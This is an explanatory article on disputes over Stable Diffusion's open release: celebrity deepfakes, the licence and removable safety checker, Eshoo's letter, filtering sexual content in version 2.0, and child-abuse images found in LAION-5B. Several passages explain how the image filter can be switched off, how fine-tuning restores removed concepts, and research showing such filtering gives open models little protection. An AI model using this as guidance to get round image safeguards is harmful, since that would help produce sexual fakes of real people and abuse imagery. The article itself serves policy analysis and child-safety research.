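# Emad Mostaque and the disputes over misuse of Stable Diffusion: deepfakes, sexual content and the LAION training data

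## The open release of August 2022 and the first objections

Stable Diffusion is a model that generates images from written descriptions. Its developers released it on August 22, 2022, for anyone to download and run for free. Emad Mostaque, founder and chief executive of the London start-up Stability AI, supplied the computing power through his company and became the model's public advocate. Within days, people were using it to make fake nude pictures of celebrities, and critics were asking whether he should have released it in that form. The dispute later widened to the training data, in which researchers found images of child abuse.

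Mostaque, who had studied computer science at Oxford and managed a hedge fund, did not invent the model. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, from August 2022, credits Patrick Esser of Runway, a maker of AI video tools, and Robin Rombach of a machine-vision group at LMU Munich, whose earlier research supplied the method, with leading the work. The group had moved from Heidelberg, and people still knew it by its old name, CompVis. The nonprofit LAION contributed the data. Its LAION-5B is a public list of more than five billion image links with captions, and the developers trained mainly on a subset that a program had selected as beautiful. Stability AI provided a cluster of 4,000 Nvidia chips and had also supported the making of LAION-5B, according to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website*.

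It is not entirely clear who released the model. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, Stability AI wrote of "our release for researchers" and said it had developed the safety filter. Yet the licence, in Hugging Face's copy of *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), names Rombach and Esser as copyright holders. In a later submission, Stability AI attributed version 1.0 to CompVis and claimed exclusive development only from version 2.0 onwards. Mostaque had already suggested something similar in October 2022, when he told users that CompVis had "full independence, relatively speaking" in decisions about the model (Drennan transcribed the session in *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*, whose file name wrongly gives the year as 2020). That may be formally correct, but Stability AI announced the release and Mostaque defended it, so it seems fair that the objections went to him.

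### How the model works, and what publication gave away

Training starts with captioned pictures. A program adds noise to each picture step by step until only noise remains. The UK Judiciary's *Getty v Stability AI Appendix A* (2025) defines this noise as random pixel values. A neural network then learns to reverse the process. Discover Magazine's *Text-To-Image AI* explains that after hundreds of millions of rounds, the network can start from pure noise and produce a coherent picture for any caption.

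Because the captions link words to appearances, the model can combine things that never appeared together. Stability AI (2023) showed Congress an example, an astronaut on a pink horse. The model can do the same with real people. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson got pictures of Tom Cruise walking through the rubble of wartime Ukraine and Boris Johnson dancing awkwardly with a young woman (Taipei Times, 2022). Most of the pictures looked fake to her, but she thought a few could fool gullible people, and she expected them to improve as people retrained the model.

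Training produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. Mostaque told users that this file compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into two gigabytes. The model could make a picture in seconds on a consumer graphics card. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, singled it out from its many rivals because people could run it at home.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can read each request, refuse it and close the user's account. A company that releases open weights, which anyone can download, loses these controls and sees neither the requests nor the pictures. A corrected version reaches only the people who choose to install it, and withdrawing the file does not affect copies people have already downloaded. Owners of a copy can also change what it draws by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of new images. Mostaque made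 this point in October, saying that if something is missing from the dataset, "you can train it back in".

OpenAI had restricted access to DALL-E 2, the model that Stable Diffusion most resembled, when it introduced it in April 2022. Three MIT researchers, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, counted ten precautions in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*. OpenAI curated the training data, brought in outside testers, kept the weights secret and made users apply and wait (it dropped the wait in late September). It screened prompts for explicit content and famous names, screened the finished images, and banned people who kept trying. NPR (2022) reported that after the first month a user got 15 free images and then had to pay, which also limits bulk abuse, even if that was not the purpose. Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly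 offensive pictures out of DALL-E 2, although their evidence was anecdotes on Reddit. Google described its Imagen model but declined to release it at all, citing the risk of misuse.

Simon Willison, a programmer, put the difference in five words. Willison (2022) wrote of Stable Diffusion's makers that "they released the whole thing".

### The licence and the safety checker

The download came with two safeguards, the first of which was the licence. Its list of forbidden uses, in AlphaNeural's copy of *Attachment A*, covers breaking any applicable law, exploiting or harming minors, spreading falsehoods to hurt people, and defaming or harassing others. A fake nude made to humiliate somebody plainly falls under that list. Anyone who shared the model had to include the terms with every copy, and anyone who built a service on it had to bind the service's users to them. An identifiable business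 therefore had something to lose by ignoring the terms, but a person using the model at home risked little, because the licence had no means of detecting misuse and the licensors could not see what that person was doing.

The second was the safety checker, a separate program that inspects a finished image and blacks it out if it seems sexual. It compares the image with a fixed list of NSFW ("not safe for work") concepts, which the developers kept hidden to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, according to a copy of the model card at DeepInfra. Because the checker acts only after the model has drawn the picture, it did not change the model's ability to draw nudity. The developers knew that this ability came from the training data. On the model card at Hugging Face, they warned that LAION-5B contains adult material and that the model was unfit for products without further safety mechanisms.

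Stability AI described the checker as a feature for the model's users, writing that it removes outputs "that may not be desired by the model user" and that users could readily adjust its settings. That is sensible for someone who asks for a portrait and does not want a nude. Mostaque described this problem in October, saying that early versions had produced topless images in response to ordinary requests for pictures of women, and "that's not what people wanted". The checker offers very little protection to a woman shown in a fake picture, because the user who made the picture wanted it.

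The company placed tighter restrictions on the hosted service it ran on its own servers than it could on the free download. When reporters asked about misuse in 2023, its spokesman Motez Bishara cited the filter and the licence, which he said extends to other companies' applications. Fortune (2023) pointed out that users could still alter the software, because the company had published the code.

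### The first weeks

Misuse began before the official launch. Stability AI had first offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and somebody leaked the file. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the episode to August 17, five days before the public release. It records that users of the 4chan message board used the file to make pornographic deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real, identifiable people) of celebrities. Mostaque later confirmed the leak.

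The leak arguably counts in Mostaque's favour, because after August 17 the weights were public whatever he did on August 22. But it also gave the company several days' warning of what some people wanted the model for, and the company still released an official version that was easier to find and came with instructions.

Reddit then banned several forums for AI-generated pornography. Casper and colleagues name three, including r/unstablediffusion, and say they were banned under Reddit's rule against non-consensual intimate media, which covers sexual images of people made or shared without their consent. The bans closed places for showing such pictures but did not affect the copies of the model on members' computers.

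The early record shows that the misuse was real and immediate, but nobody could say how widespread it was. The Incident Database entry rests on a single TechCrunch article. The OECD's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation* (2022), an entry in that organisation's log of AI incidents, mentions trauma and violations of privacy, but its summary is AI-generated from news reports and includes no count of victims or images.

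Press criticism centered on the comparison with OpenAI. Axios' *AI-generated images open multiple cans of worms* (2022) described Stability AI's approach as mostly "anything goes", while OpenAI blocked violence, pornography and pictures of celebrities. Mostaque acknowledged that people were misusing the model. In The Verge's *Anyone can use this AI art generator*, he said he had seen small children and ninety-year-olds create for the first time, and had "also seen people create amazingly hateful things".

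### Eshoo's letter

The most formal objection came from Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from California. On September 22 she urged the White House's National Security Advisor and the director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy to address "this and similar unsafe releases" with whatever powers they had, including export controls, and to brief her office on any further powers the executive might need. She compared AI models to nuclear materials, which can yield energy or atrocities, and asked the officials to investigate whether the export rules for such dual-use technology could also cover models. The full text is available from Vote Smart, an archive of politicians' statements.

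In the October session, Mostaque said Eshoo had asked for Stability AI to "be classified as dual-use technology and be banned by the NSA". The first half is close enough, but the second names the wrong agency. Her letter does not mention the National Security Agency, which gathers signals intelligence. The slip is easy to explain, since *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022), a reply to Eshoo from the Foundation for American Innovation, abbreviates the National Security Advisor to "NSA". Eshoo also never used the word "banned" about the company, and she praised its aim of democratizing AI. Mostaque exaggerated her request, but it did threaten his way of releasing models, since it is hard to see how anyone could apply export controls without stopping the open release of a file that the whole world can download.

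Her own case has weak spots. She wrote that Stability AI "took no discernable steps" against misuse, but two paragraphs later she described the licence and the filter. Her better complaint was that these were easy to get around. She also emphasised a message in which Mostaque told users of the company's Discord, a chat forum, that if they wanted NSFW or offensive images they should "make it on your own GPUs when the model is released". She took this, together with his advice on which graphics cards would work, as directions for misuse. It could equally be a moderator's rule about what people may do on the company's servers. Under either reading, though, he knew before launch that some users wanted such material, and he told them to make it on their own hardware, where he could not see it.

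Eshoo thought it "both plausible and probable" that people had already made pornographic images of real minors. She gave no example, and conceded that no one could know the extent of illegal use because the model was open. She also suggested, citing press reports, that Stability AI had released the model to attract funding. In October the company announced that it had raised $101 million. Mostaque told Sifted, a start-up news site, that his investors put no commercial pressure on him, but this doesn't quite address Eshoo's suggestion about why he released the model when he did.

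### Charges and replies

The first charge is that the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the risks and designed its blocks to address them, and Casper and colleagues cite an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were already pornographic, almost all of women. They describe a journalist who received death threats after a fake sex video of her spread, and stopped writing for months. In their view, the new models reduced the effort involved, because older methods needed many pictures of the victim, or time, or skill.

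Mostaque's main reply was that responsibility lies with the user. Sun's *Complexities in Generative AI Art* quotes him as saying that it was "peoples' responsibility as to whether they are ethical, moral, and legal" in using the technology, and he told the October audience much the same about copyright. He expected 99 percent of users to mean well, but even if he was right, the rest could do a great deal of harm. Stability AI reported that 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day before launch. If 1 percent of them had meant harm and used the model as much as the others, they would have made 17,000 images a day.

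Ryan Khurana, an executive at the generative-AI company WOMBO.ai, made the most careful version of the argument in the Foundation for American Innovation's reply to Eshoo. He wrote that nobody restricts Photoshop in advance because some people abuse it, and that the law should punish offenders after the fact. Societies treat most tools this way, but the approach depends on finding the offender, which is difficult when a picture is made on a private machine and posted under a pseudonym. Casper and colleagues report that police had told victims to "go offline".

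Mostaque thought the law should determine what users were free to make. He said that "if it's legal, then it should be allowed", and that if it is illegal, "we should at least take some steps". Beyond that he favoured "localised ethics and morality", because standards differ so much from place to place. (The transcript has him add that it is "our place to kind of police that", but a "not" has probably dropped out, since he said later in the session that "we don't police it, we don't control it".) He granted that the law varies by country too. But this test protects an adult depicted in a fake sexual image only where a statute already does, and a picture posted online can spread to places with different standards.

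The second charge is that nobody could recall the release. Mostaque hardly disagreed. He wanted to give up control of the model, and in return he expected thousands or millions of people to build on it. He also told Olson that "the instability and chaos" from fakes "was coming anyway", and that people would learn to shrug at a shocking picture as something "just created". That skepticism might reduce the harm from a forged photograph of a politician. It seems much less useful to a woman whose colleagues are passing round a sexual image of her, which can humiliate her even if they all know it is fake.

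Olson thought that someone else would have released an open image generator if Mostaque had not, and Casper and colleagues allowed that such generators were "probably always inevitable". They objected to the timing, because each delay gives lawmakers and safety researchers time to catch up, and less than five months separated DALL-E 2 from an open equivalent. Late in 2022 Mostaque told Mercury that nobody could build such a model except his own company and "the big tech guys". If so, an open release depended largely on him, because the big companies were holding their models back. But he also said that training took 150,000 chip-hours at about $4 each, or some $600,000, which a great many organisations could afford. The cost figure is the better guide, and it suggests that an open model of this kind was likely before long even without Mostaque, though probably not by that August.

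The third charge concerns oversight. Olson argued that democracy relies on governance, and she saw little evidence of oversight for tools like Stable Diffusion. Mostaque told her that several thousand developers and supporters had deliberated on Discord about when the model would be safe to release. "So that is something," she wrote, but she added that its use would go largely unpoliced now that it was out. The people on Discord wanted the model, and the forum gave no say to those who would appear in its images and had no power over anything after the launch.

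Mostaque responded by asking who else should decide. He did not want "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" controlling such models, and he called his own "one of the ultimate tools for freedom of expression" on The New York Times podcast *Generative AI is Here. Who Should Control It?* (2022). This is the strongest part of his defence, and his critics partly agreed with it. Olson agreed that monopolistic companies should not be the sole gatekeepers. Casper and colleagues wrote that nobody should trust a small set of executives with powerful AI, but they concluded that researchers should build fewer such systems, whereas Mostaque wanted more people to have them.

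It fits poorly with how he ran his own company. In August he had said that only Stability AI's 75 employees held voting rights. In October he told users that he personally had "control of board, ordinary common everything", an arrangement he called "not ideal" and meant to replace. By then he was also saying that the next version was late because the developers had asked for more time over what he called "edge cases of danger".

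## Versions 1.5 and 2.0: delay, dispute and the removal of sexual content

In the October session that Drennan transcribed, Mostaque said the delayed version 1.5 "isn't that big an improvement over 1.4" and gave several reasons for holding it back. The developers wanted more time to plan how to release image generators, because "there's always people who want to spoil the party", and he said he had not pushed for the delay himself. Stability AI was also taking over the model's code repository from CompVis and had brought in lawyers for the transfer. He was also worried about politicians, mentioning Eshoo's letter and "European Parliament actions", and said things would get "very messy" unless the company released this class of models responsibly.

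He did not say what the dangerous cases were, but he called the company's language models "pretty straightforward" by comparison, so the worry was about pictures. Sexual images of real people or of children are the obvious candidates. The delay could do little for the people in such pictures, because version 1.4 was already public and, by his own account, nearly as good. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a judgment in a copyright and trade mark case, cites a company figure of more than 200,000 downloads by mid-October. At most, the delay kept Stability AI from adding to the problem while it prepared something different.

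### Runway publishes version 1.5

Runway did not wait, and in October it put version 1.5 on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee julien-c then announced that Stability AI had asked Hugging Face to take the model down, "characterizing it as a leak of their IP". Hugging Face did not know what agreements, if any, the two companies had made. It marked the page as disputed and asked both companies to explain themselves in public.

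Runway's chief executive replied in the thread, denying any breach and describing version 1.5 as a continuation of Esser and Rombach's research. He pointedly thanked Stability AI, which most people took to be the model's owner, for its "compute donation". Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the thread.

Who was in the right depends partly on the licence. One user pointed out that version 1.5 was built by further training earlier versions, whose licence gave everyone an irrevocable right to distribute such derivatives. That reading seems sound, though it wouldn't settle whether Runway had privately promised to wait. Mostaque had also weakened his position in the October session. Asked how users could be sure that Stability AI would not close its models as OpenAI had, he said that his developers' contracts let them release any model they worked on, and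 that "legally, we can't stop them". The promise didn't cover Runway, which was a separate company, but it was still odd to request a takedown after making it.

Hugging Face's notice mentions intellectual property but not harm. Daniel Jeffries of Stability AI made the case for waiting in a separate essay that week. Many users in the thread were unpersuaded and thanked Runway for releasing the model uncensored. A few feared that Runway had given Congress a reason to restrict open models altogether. One commenter thought the developers could easily have cleaned the training data from the start if they had been interested. Another argued that restrictions on later versions would lead fewer people to upgrade, and that detecting and prosecuting illegal uses made more sense.

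The High Court later called version 1.5 "unofficial", but offenders adopted it to make abuse images, and it eventually disappeared from Hugging Face.

### Children or pornography

Stability AI launched version 2.0 on November 24, 2022. Rombach had joined the company as head of research that autumn, and the licence now named Stability AI as a copyright owner. The developers trained the model from scratch instead of building on the 1.x weights, so they could reconsider its training data. They removed sexual images before training began. This filtering is meant to leave the model unable to draw such images well, whereas the safety checker hides them after they are generated.

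Mostaque presented the change as child protection. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote on Discord, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

An image generator may be able to produce abuse images without having been trained on any, as Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. US law defines child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as a depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. This definition combines two concepts, and image generators can combine concepts that appear only separately in their training data, such as an astronaut and a pink horse. A developer who removes every known abuse image but keeps ordinary pictures of children and ordinary adult pornography therefore leaves both concepts in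 the data. Removing either concept prevents the combination, and a filter that caught every image of children, or every sexual image, would also remove the abuse images.

Mostaque was right on this point, and child-safety organisations came to a similar view. Creţu and colleagues report that two nonprofits, Thorn and All Tech is Human, recommend keeping children out of datasets that include adult sexual content, and that OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. The word "open" in his remark also matters, because only a company that hosts its own model can try to block requests that combine children and sexual content.

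By the standard Mostaque set in November, he should not have backed the release of versions 1.1 to 1.4 in August. They were open models, and their developers had trained them on data that included both children and adult material. He may have adopted that standard only in the autumn, which would fit the talk in October of dangerous cases. But Eshoo had raised the danger of sexual images of minors in September, and the developers' model card had warned about adult material from the start.

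Removing pornography from the training data was more practical than removing images of children. A general-purpose image generator that cannot draw a family is of limited use, while most businesses can do without nudity. Removing sexual content should also make it harder to produce fake nudes of adults, which removing children would not do. A more drastic option was to remove people entirely, which prevents abuse images but leaves a model few people would want. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose developers, Nichol and colleagues, did this and afterwards could not get it to draw a person.

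### The filter and its cut-offs

The filter used a classifier, a program that LAION had built to recognise sexual images. It gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, roughly the estimated probability that the picture is unsafe. The developers choose a cut-off and remove every picture that scores above it. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the cut-off for version 2.0 as 0.1 and describes it as "conservative".

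Suppose the classifier gives a mountain landscape a 0.02 probability of being pornographic, a family in swimwear on a beach 0.30, and a pornographic photograph 0.99. With a cut-off of 0.1, only the landscape stays. The filter removes the innocent family photograph, even though its score means it is probably not pornographic, because the developers decided not to accept even a one-in-ten chance. This is a sensible way to catch pornography, but it also removes many ordinary pictures of people.

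That is what happened. In Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company acknowledged that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. It had listened to them, it wrote, and version 2.1 used a less aggressive setting that still removed adult content. Apple's copy of the model card at Hugging Face gives the new cut-off as 0.98. (Microsoft's copy of the 2.1 card still has 0.1 in its section on training data, so it is easy to miss the change.)

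With the threshold at 0.98, the photograph of the family on the beach is included again and the pornographic one is still excluded. But a picture with a score of 0.90 is now included too, even though the classifier rates it as very likely to be sexual. Classifiers of this kind often give scores close to 0 or 1, so the change may have let in less nudity than the higher threshold would lead one to expect. Even so, 0.98 is hard to describe as cautious, and the company had adopted it within two weeks of the launch.

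The looser filter applied only to the final stretch of version 2.1's training. The basic version of 2.0 had gone through 1.4 million training steps at the strict cut-off, and version 2.1 added 220,000 at the looser one, about 14 percent of the total. For the version that makes larger images, the share was about 8 percent. But even a short stretch of further training can change a model considerably, and Stability AI was counting on this to improve the model's pictures of people.

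### Artists and celebrities

Users also noticed that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to a prompt no longer produced images resembling his work. Rutkowski, a game artist, had publicly objected to AI copies of his style. Celebrities were less recognisable too. Many users assumed that Stability AI had removed the artists along with the pornography.

Mostaque said it had not. He told users the cause was a new text encoder, the part of the model that converts a prompt into numbers that guide image generation. Earlier versions used OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data OpenAI had never disclosed. Version 2.0 used OpenCLIP, which was trained on LAION's data. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," he wrote. If an artist's name rarely appears with matching pictures in the encoder's training data, typing that name has little effect, even if the artist's work is in the data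 used to train the rest of the model.

The explanation holds up reasonably well. Both the model card and the High Court's judgment confirm the switch, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* calls the new encoder the most relevant change in the release. Mostaque had also told users in October that training the open encoder took 1.2 million chip-hours, eight times as many as Stable Diffusion itself, so the switch was not a last-minute attempt to placate artists. Fortune (2022) reported that he was less keen to discuss whether the company wanted to avoid lawsuits, and called that a reasonable assumption. Both explanations could be true. For celebrities, the NSFW filter probably also played a part, since it had removed so many pictures of people.

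This side effect made fakes of famous people somewhat harder to produce, but it did not protect private people, whose names neither encoder would have linked to their appearance.

### The charge of censorship

The Verge covered the reaction in a 2022 article headlined "Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder and users are mad". Users accused Stability AI of censorship, as they had accused OpenAI and Midjourney before it. Unstable Diffusion, a community project for NSFW images, began planning a Kickstarter campaign to pay for models without restrictions. One of its moderators told The Decoder that nothing blocks an artist's brush from drawing anything. The comparison isn't very good, because a brush supplies none of the skill. Stability AI was declining to provide a model that could generate nudes, which didn't stop anyone from drawing them.

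One of Mostaque's two answers was that no critic had given a comprehensible reason for publishing a model that contained both NSFW material and images of children. This was a fair challenge, but it did not rule out a separate model with adult content and no images of children, which might have satisfied many of the critics.

He also answered that users could put the sexual content back. He compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base that people could top as they liked by fine-tuning it, and The Decoder reports his view that it is much easier to add something to a trained model than to remove it. This makes sense as product design, because businesses can have a model without sexual content while artists who want nudes can add them with some extra work.

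As a child protection measure, the filter undercuts the original argument. The base model could still generate images of children, so anyone who added sexual content to it, even for a legal purpose, would bring back the combination that Mostaque had said an open model could not have. The filter did mean that Stability AI no longer supplied both, which matters morally and perhaps legally. In 2022, nobody had measured whether it made abuse images much harder to produce.

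### Testing the idea

Three years later, Creţu and colleagues tested removing images of children from the training data, the option Mostaque had passed over. They chose it because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct".

The best of more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children in captioned images found 94 percent of the pictures with children but wrongly flagged 35 percent of those without. In a dataset of billions of images, the 6 percent it missed would amount to millions of pictures.

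They then trained small models with Stable Diffusion's architecture on two public datasets, one of 2.3 million images and one of 34 million. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the images and another on what was left after filtering out children. Testing with real abuse imagery would have been illegal and unethical, so they tested whether the models could produce a child wearing glasses, with the glasses standing in for the sexual element. They chose glasses because, like nudity, glasses can affect how recognisable a person is and whether viewers see a child. Human raters judged whether each picture showed what the researchers had asked for.

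Filtering made the task harder, but not by much. The researchers calculated how many attempts a user would need for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. With the filtered models, it was 12 attempts on the smaller dataset and 9 on the larger. Twelve attempts corresponds to a success rate of a little over one in five per attempt, which is no real obstacle when an image takes seconds. The filter did have some effect on the output, since the children in these pictures looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models.

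A modest amount of fine-tuning then removed most of the remaining protection. Afterwards, the filtered model needed one more attempt than the unfiltered one on the smaller dataset, and no more on the larger. When the researchers adapted models to depict a particular child, filtering made no significant difference.

The researchers also simulated a perfect filter, since the real one might have failed only because it missed some images. They used a Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, after the developers had trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the model could not have seen it. No prompt they tried produced the character, but after fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses. They concluded that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones.

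These models were small, and glasses are a much simpler addition than what they stood for. The researchers expect the task to be even easier with larger models, which seems likely, but they did not test this. They also did not test the removal of sexual content, so their results are only indirectly relevant to Stability AI's choice.

The Pokémon result applies best to the removal of sexual content, because it has nothing to do with children. If people can teach a model a character absent from its training data, they can presumably teach it nudity. The detection problem probably applies too, and may be worse because sexual content is much harder to define. The filter removed a large share of the ordinary images of people from version 2.0's training data, yet Creţu and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which 2.x models still produced sexually explicit images.

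Mostaque's choice to remove sexual content rather than images of children also had a drawback, because a large community wanted that content back in the model. Adult pornography is legal in most places and abundant online, so members of that community could retrain the model openly and share the result. An offender could then download a model capable of depicting both children and sexual content without retraining anything. It is hard to imagine a similar public campaign to put children back into a pornographic model.

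Removing children from the training data has drawbacks that removing pornography avoids. The child-filtered models had trouble drawing playgrounds, and they tended not to draw young women when asked for a "woman" or a "mother". The filter in version 2.0 presumably did stop some misuse by people who would never retrain a model, as well as unwanted nudity in response to innocent requests. It would have helped more on a service that Stability AI ran itself, where users could not alter the weights.

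None of this applied to people who kept using the older versions. The commenter on Hugging Face had predicted that many would, and in 2025 Creţu and colleagues still described the 1.x models as popular for making abuse images.

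## Child abuse images in the LAION-5B training data

In 2022 Mostaque argued against mixing children and pornography in an open model, referring to ordinary pictures of children. In December 2023 David Thiel reported that LAION-5B also contained links to photographs of real children being sexually abused. Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group working on harms from technology.

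### Earlier warnings

Researchers had criticised LAION's data since 2021, when Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe audited LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that Birhane and various colleagues found significant rates of explicit images, stereotypes and racial slurs in that audit and in later work on the English part of LAION-5B. Google's Imagen team found similar content in LAION-400M.

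LAION largely accepted the criticism. It approved the data for academic work only in the datasheet for *LAION-5B*, the 2022 paper that introduced the dataset. LAION wrote that putting a model into production with the dataset as it stood was "neither safe nor responsible". The datasheet names Hugging Face and Stability AI as the work's sponsors.

LAION also knew that the links might include abuse images. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, told a researcher on Discord in 2021 that the team had tried to remove such material but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022, the month Stable Diffusion was released, someone reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face. Seven months later, a LAION-5B engineer replied that the link was dead but that he had removed it anyway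 because of its caption.

By then offenders were already using the finished models to produce CSAM. *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), a joint report published in June 2023 by the Observatory and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, described how people were doing this with open image models and warned that fakes indistinguishable from photographs would soon be common. The report covered what the models produced, but nobody had yet measured how much abuse material was in their training data, partly because US law does not let ordinary researchers search for it.

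### How Thiel searched the dataset

Thiel began investigating in September 2023, after the AI researcher Alex Champandard told him about a suspicious caption. Champandard's sample produced no matches, but it led Thiel to ask how to search billions of links without looking at the pictures. *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) gives Thiel's account of his method.

He started with the links that LAION had scored as most likely to be NSFW. LAION had scored every image with the classifier that Stability AI later used to filter version 2.0. This classifier had been trained on about 682,000 pictures in five categories, according to *LAION-5B* (2022). None of the categories dealt with child abuse, but the scores could still narrow the search. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that the Observatory examined more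 than 32 million entries, which is about half of one percent of the dataset.

Thiel then sent links to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching service, which fetched each picture, computed a digital fingerprint and compared it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. This meant Stanford never had to download the pictures. A picture can still match after small changes. When PhotoDNA found a match, Thiel passed the link to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff may lawfully view such material. They confirmed the match, rejected it as false, or recorded that they could not judge the person's age.

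Thiel used the confirmed images to search for similar ones. Models represent each picture as a list of numbers, and pictures with similar content have similar numbers, so he could find the entries closest to a confirmed abuse image and send those to PhotoDNA as well. The outside check was important because a mistaken match would have led him to search for more images resembling an unrelated picture.

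MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the first pass over one segment of the data found 27 matches. Searching around those matches produced 2,773 more candidates, of which 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA recognised 88 of those. Of those 88, only 43 were distinct images, because some appeared up to eight times.

Hash matching can only find images that somebody has already catalogued. To look for uncatalogued ones, Thiel ran unmatched pictures through a Thorn classifier in a temporary cloud environment and sent the highest-scoring links to C3P. He also compared exact fingerprints stored in the dataset with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of abuse images. Exact fingerprints stop matching if anything in the file changes, but this check did not require the picture to be online.

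### How many images there were

Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. In The Verge, David (2023, *AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery*) reported at least 1,679 illegal images. Gupta (2024, *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*) repeated the number, but neither explained it. LAION later described the 1,008 as links that were still live, so the 1,679 might include known images that had since gone offline, but that is a guess.

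These figures are all counts of links, and anyone who wants to train a model on LAION-5B must download the pictures separately. This gave LAION a possible legal defence, because it is unclear how US law treats a list of links to abuse images. The defence is less helpful to people who downloaded the pictures to train models. Thiel wrote that a copy of the dataset would contain thousands of illegal images even if its pictures were downloaded as late as the end of 2023.

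The true number is probably higher. Lists of known images are incomplete, and LAION's scores, which determined where Thiel looked first, are sometimes wrong. About 30 percent of the links he checked were already dead, so a developer who downloaded the pictures in 2022 would have received some that he could no longer test. Abuse images probably disappear faster than other pictures because people work to take them down. Thiel thought the real total was at least 30 percent higher, and his "gut feeling" was two to five times what he had found.

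LAION disagreed. When it cleaned the dataset, it compared the entries with more than 16 million fingerprints from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed (LAION, 2024). Together with Thiel's list, these fingerprints matched 2,236 links, including his 1,008. LAION called this a strict upper bound and said the number of working links was probably much lower because so many were dead.

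That is a fair argument about the danger of the list in 2024, but it is misleading for a model trained in 2022, because a link that is dead now may have worked then. The bound also covers only images that the organisations already knew about. It is still evidence against the top of Thiel's range, because a search of the whole dataset with far more fingerprints did not find many thousands of known images.

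### Did these images give the model its ability?

Fortune (2023) reported that before Thiel's study, researchers had generally assumed that image generators produced abuse images by combining adult pornography with innocent pictures of children. Some coverage of the study implied that Thiel had found the real explanation. The Stanford Internet Observatory's headline, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, encouraged that reading.

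Thiel was more careful in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). He wrote that the number of abuse images did not necessarily mean they had drastically changed what the model could do, beyond its ability to combine the concepts of children and sexual activity, but that "it likely does still exert influence". Speaking to Hendrix, he attributed the ability to the combination of pornography, pictures of children and abuse images in the broad cross-section of data on which the developers had trained the first versions.

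The proportions suggest that Stable Diffusion's ability to generate child abuse images came mostly from combining what it learned from pornography with what it learned from other images of children. If 3,226 entries were abuse images, that is about one in 1.8 million, and even five times as many would be about one in 360,000. The training data contained far more pornography and far more images of children. Later experiments by Creţu and colleagues, with children and glasses, also suggest that a model can draw a combination without being trained on examples of it. Nobody has measured the effect of the abuse images by training the same version of Stable Diffusion with and without them.

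*Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, Thorn's case study of version 1.5, allows for both explanations. Thorn calls removing the abuse images necessary but not sufficient, because the model could still combine the two concepts. It also doubts that careful developers could have prevented most of the misuse by themselves. Offenders mostly used versions that hobbyists had trained further on pornography, so cleaner original data would have had a limited effect unless those hobbyists had been equally careful.

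This makes the finding less important as an explanation of the misuse than it first appeared, but it is still serious for the children in the photographs. Pictures repeated in the training data can make a model's output resemble particular people, and *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that researchers have got Stable Diffusion to reproduce some training images almost exactly. A victim may also object to a company building a product from pictures of her abuse, even if nobody can detect them in the result. Dan Sexton of the Internet Watch Foundation told 404 Media that there was no reason such images should ever be in a dataset.

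### Who was responsible for the data and the model

LAION, which was responsible for the list, had tried to filter out abuse images with its own software and a set of keywords, some of which Thiel thought made little sense. "They made an attempt that was not nearly enough," he told 404 Media. He said LAION could have removed every known abuse image while compiling the dataset if it had worked with a child-safety organisation. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, told Bloomberg earlier in 2023 that he knew of no such images but had not reviewed the data in great depth. In December 2023 LAION described its filters as "rigorous", but by the following August it had adopted Thiel's view of the method, writing that filters alone were not reliable enough and recommending lists of known images.

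NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave the LAION-5B paper an award. Gupta writes that reviewers had raised severe ethical concerns, but that the ethics reviewers recommended accepting the paper because the dataset would circulate anyway. Mostaque had defended the release of Stable Diffusion on similar grounds.

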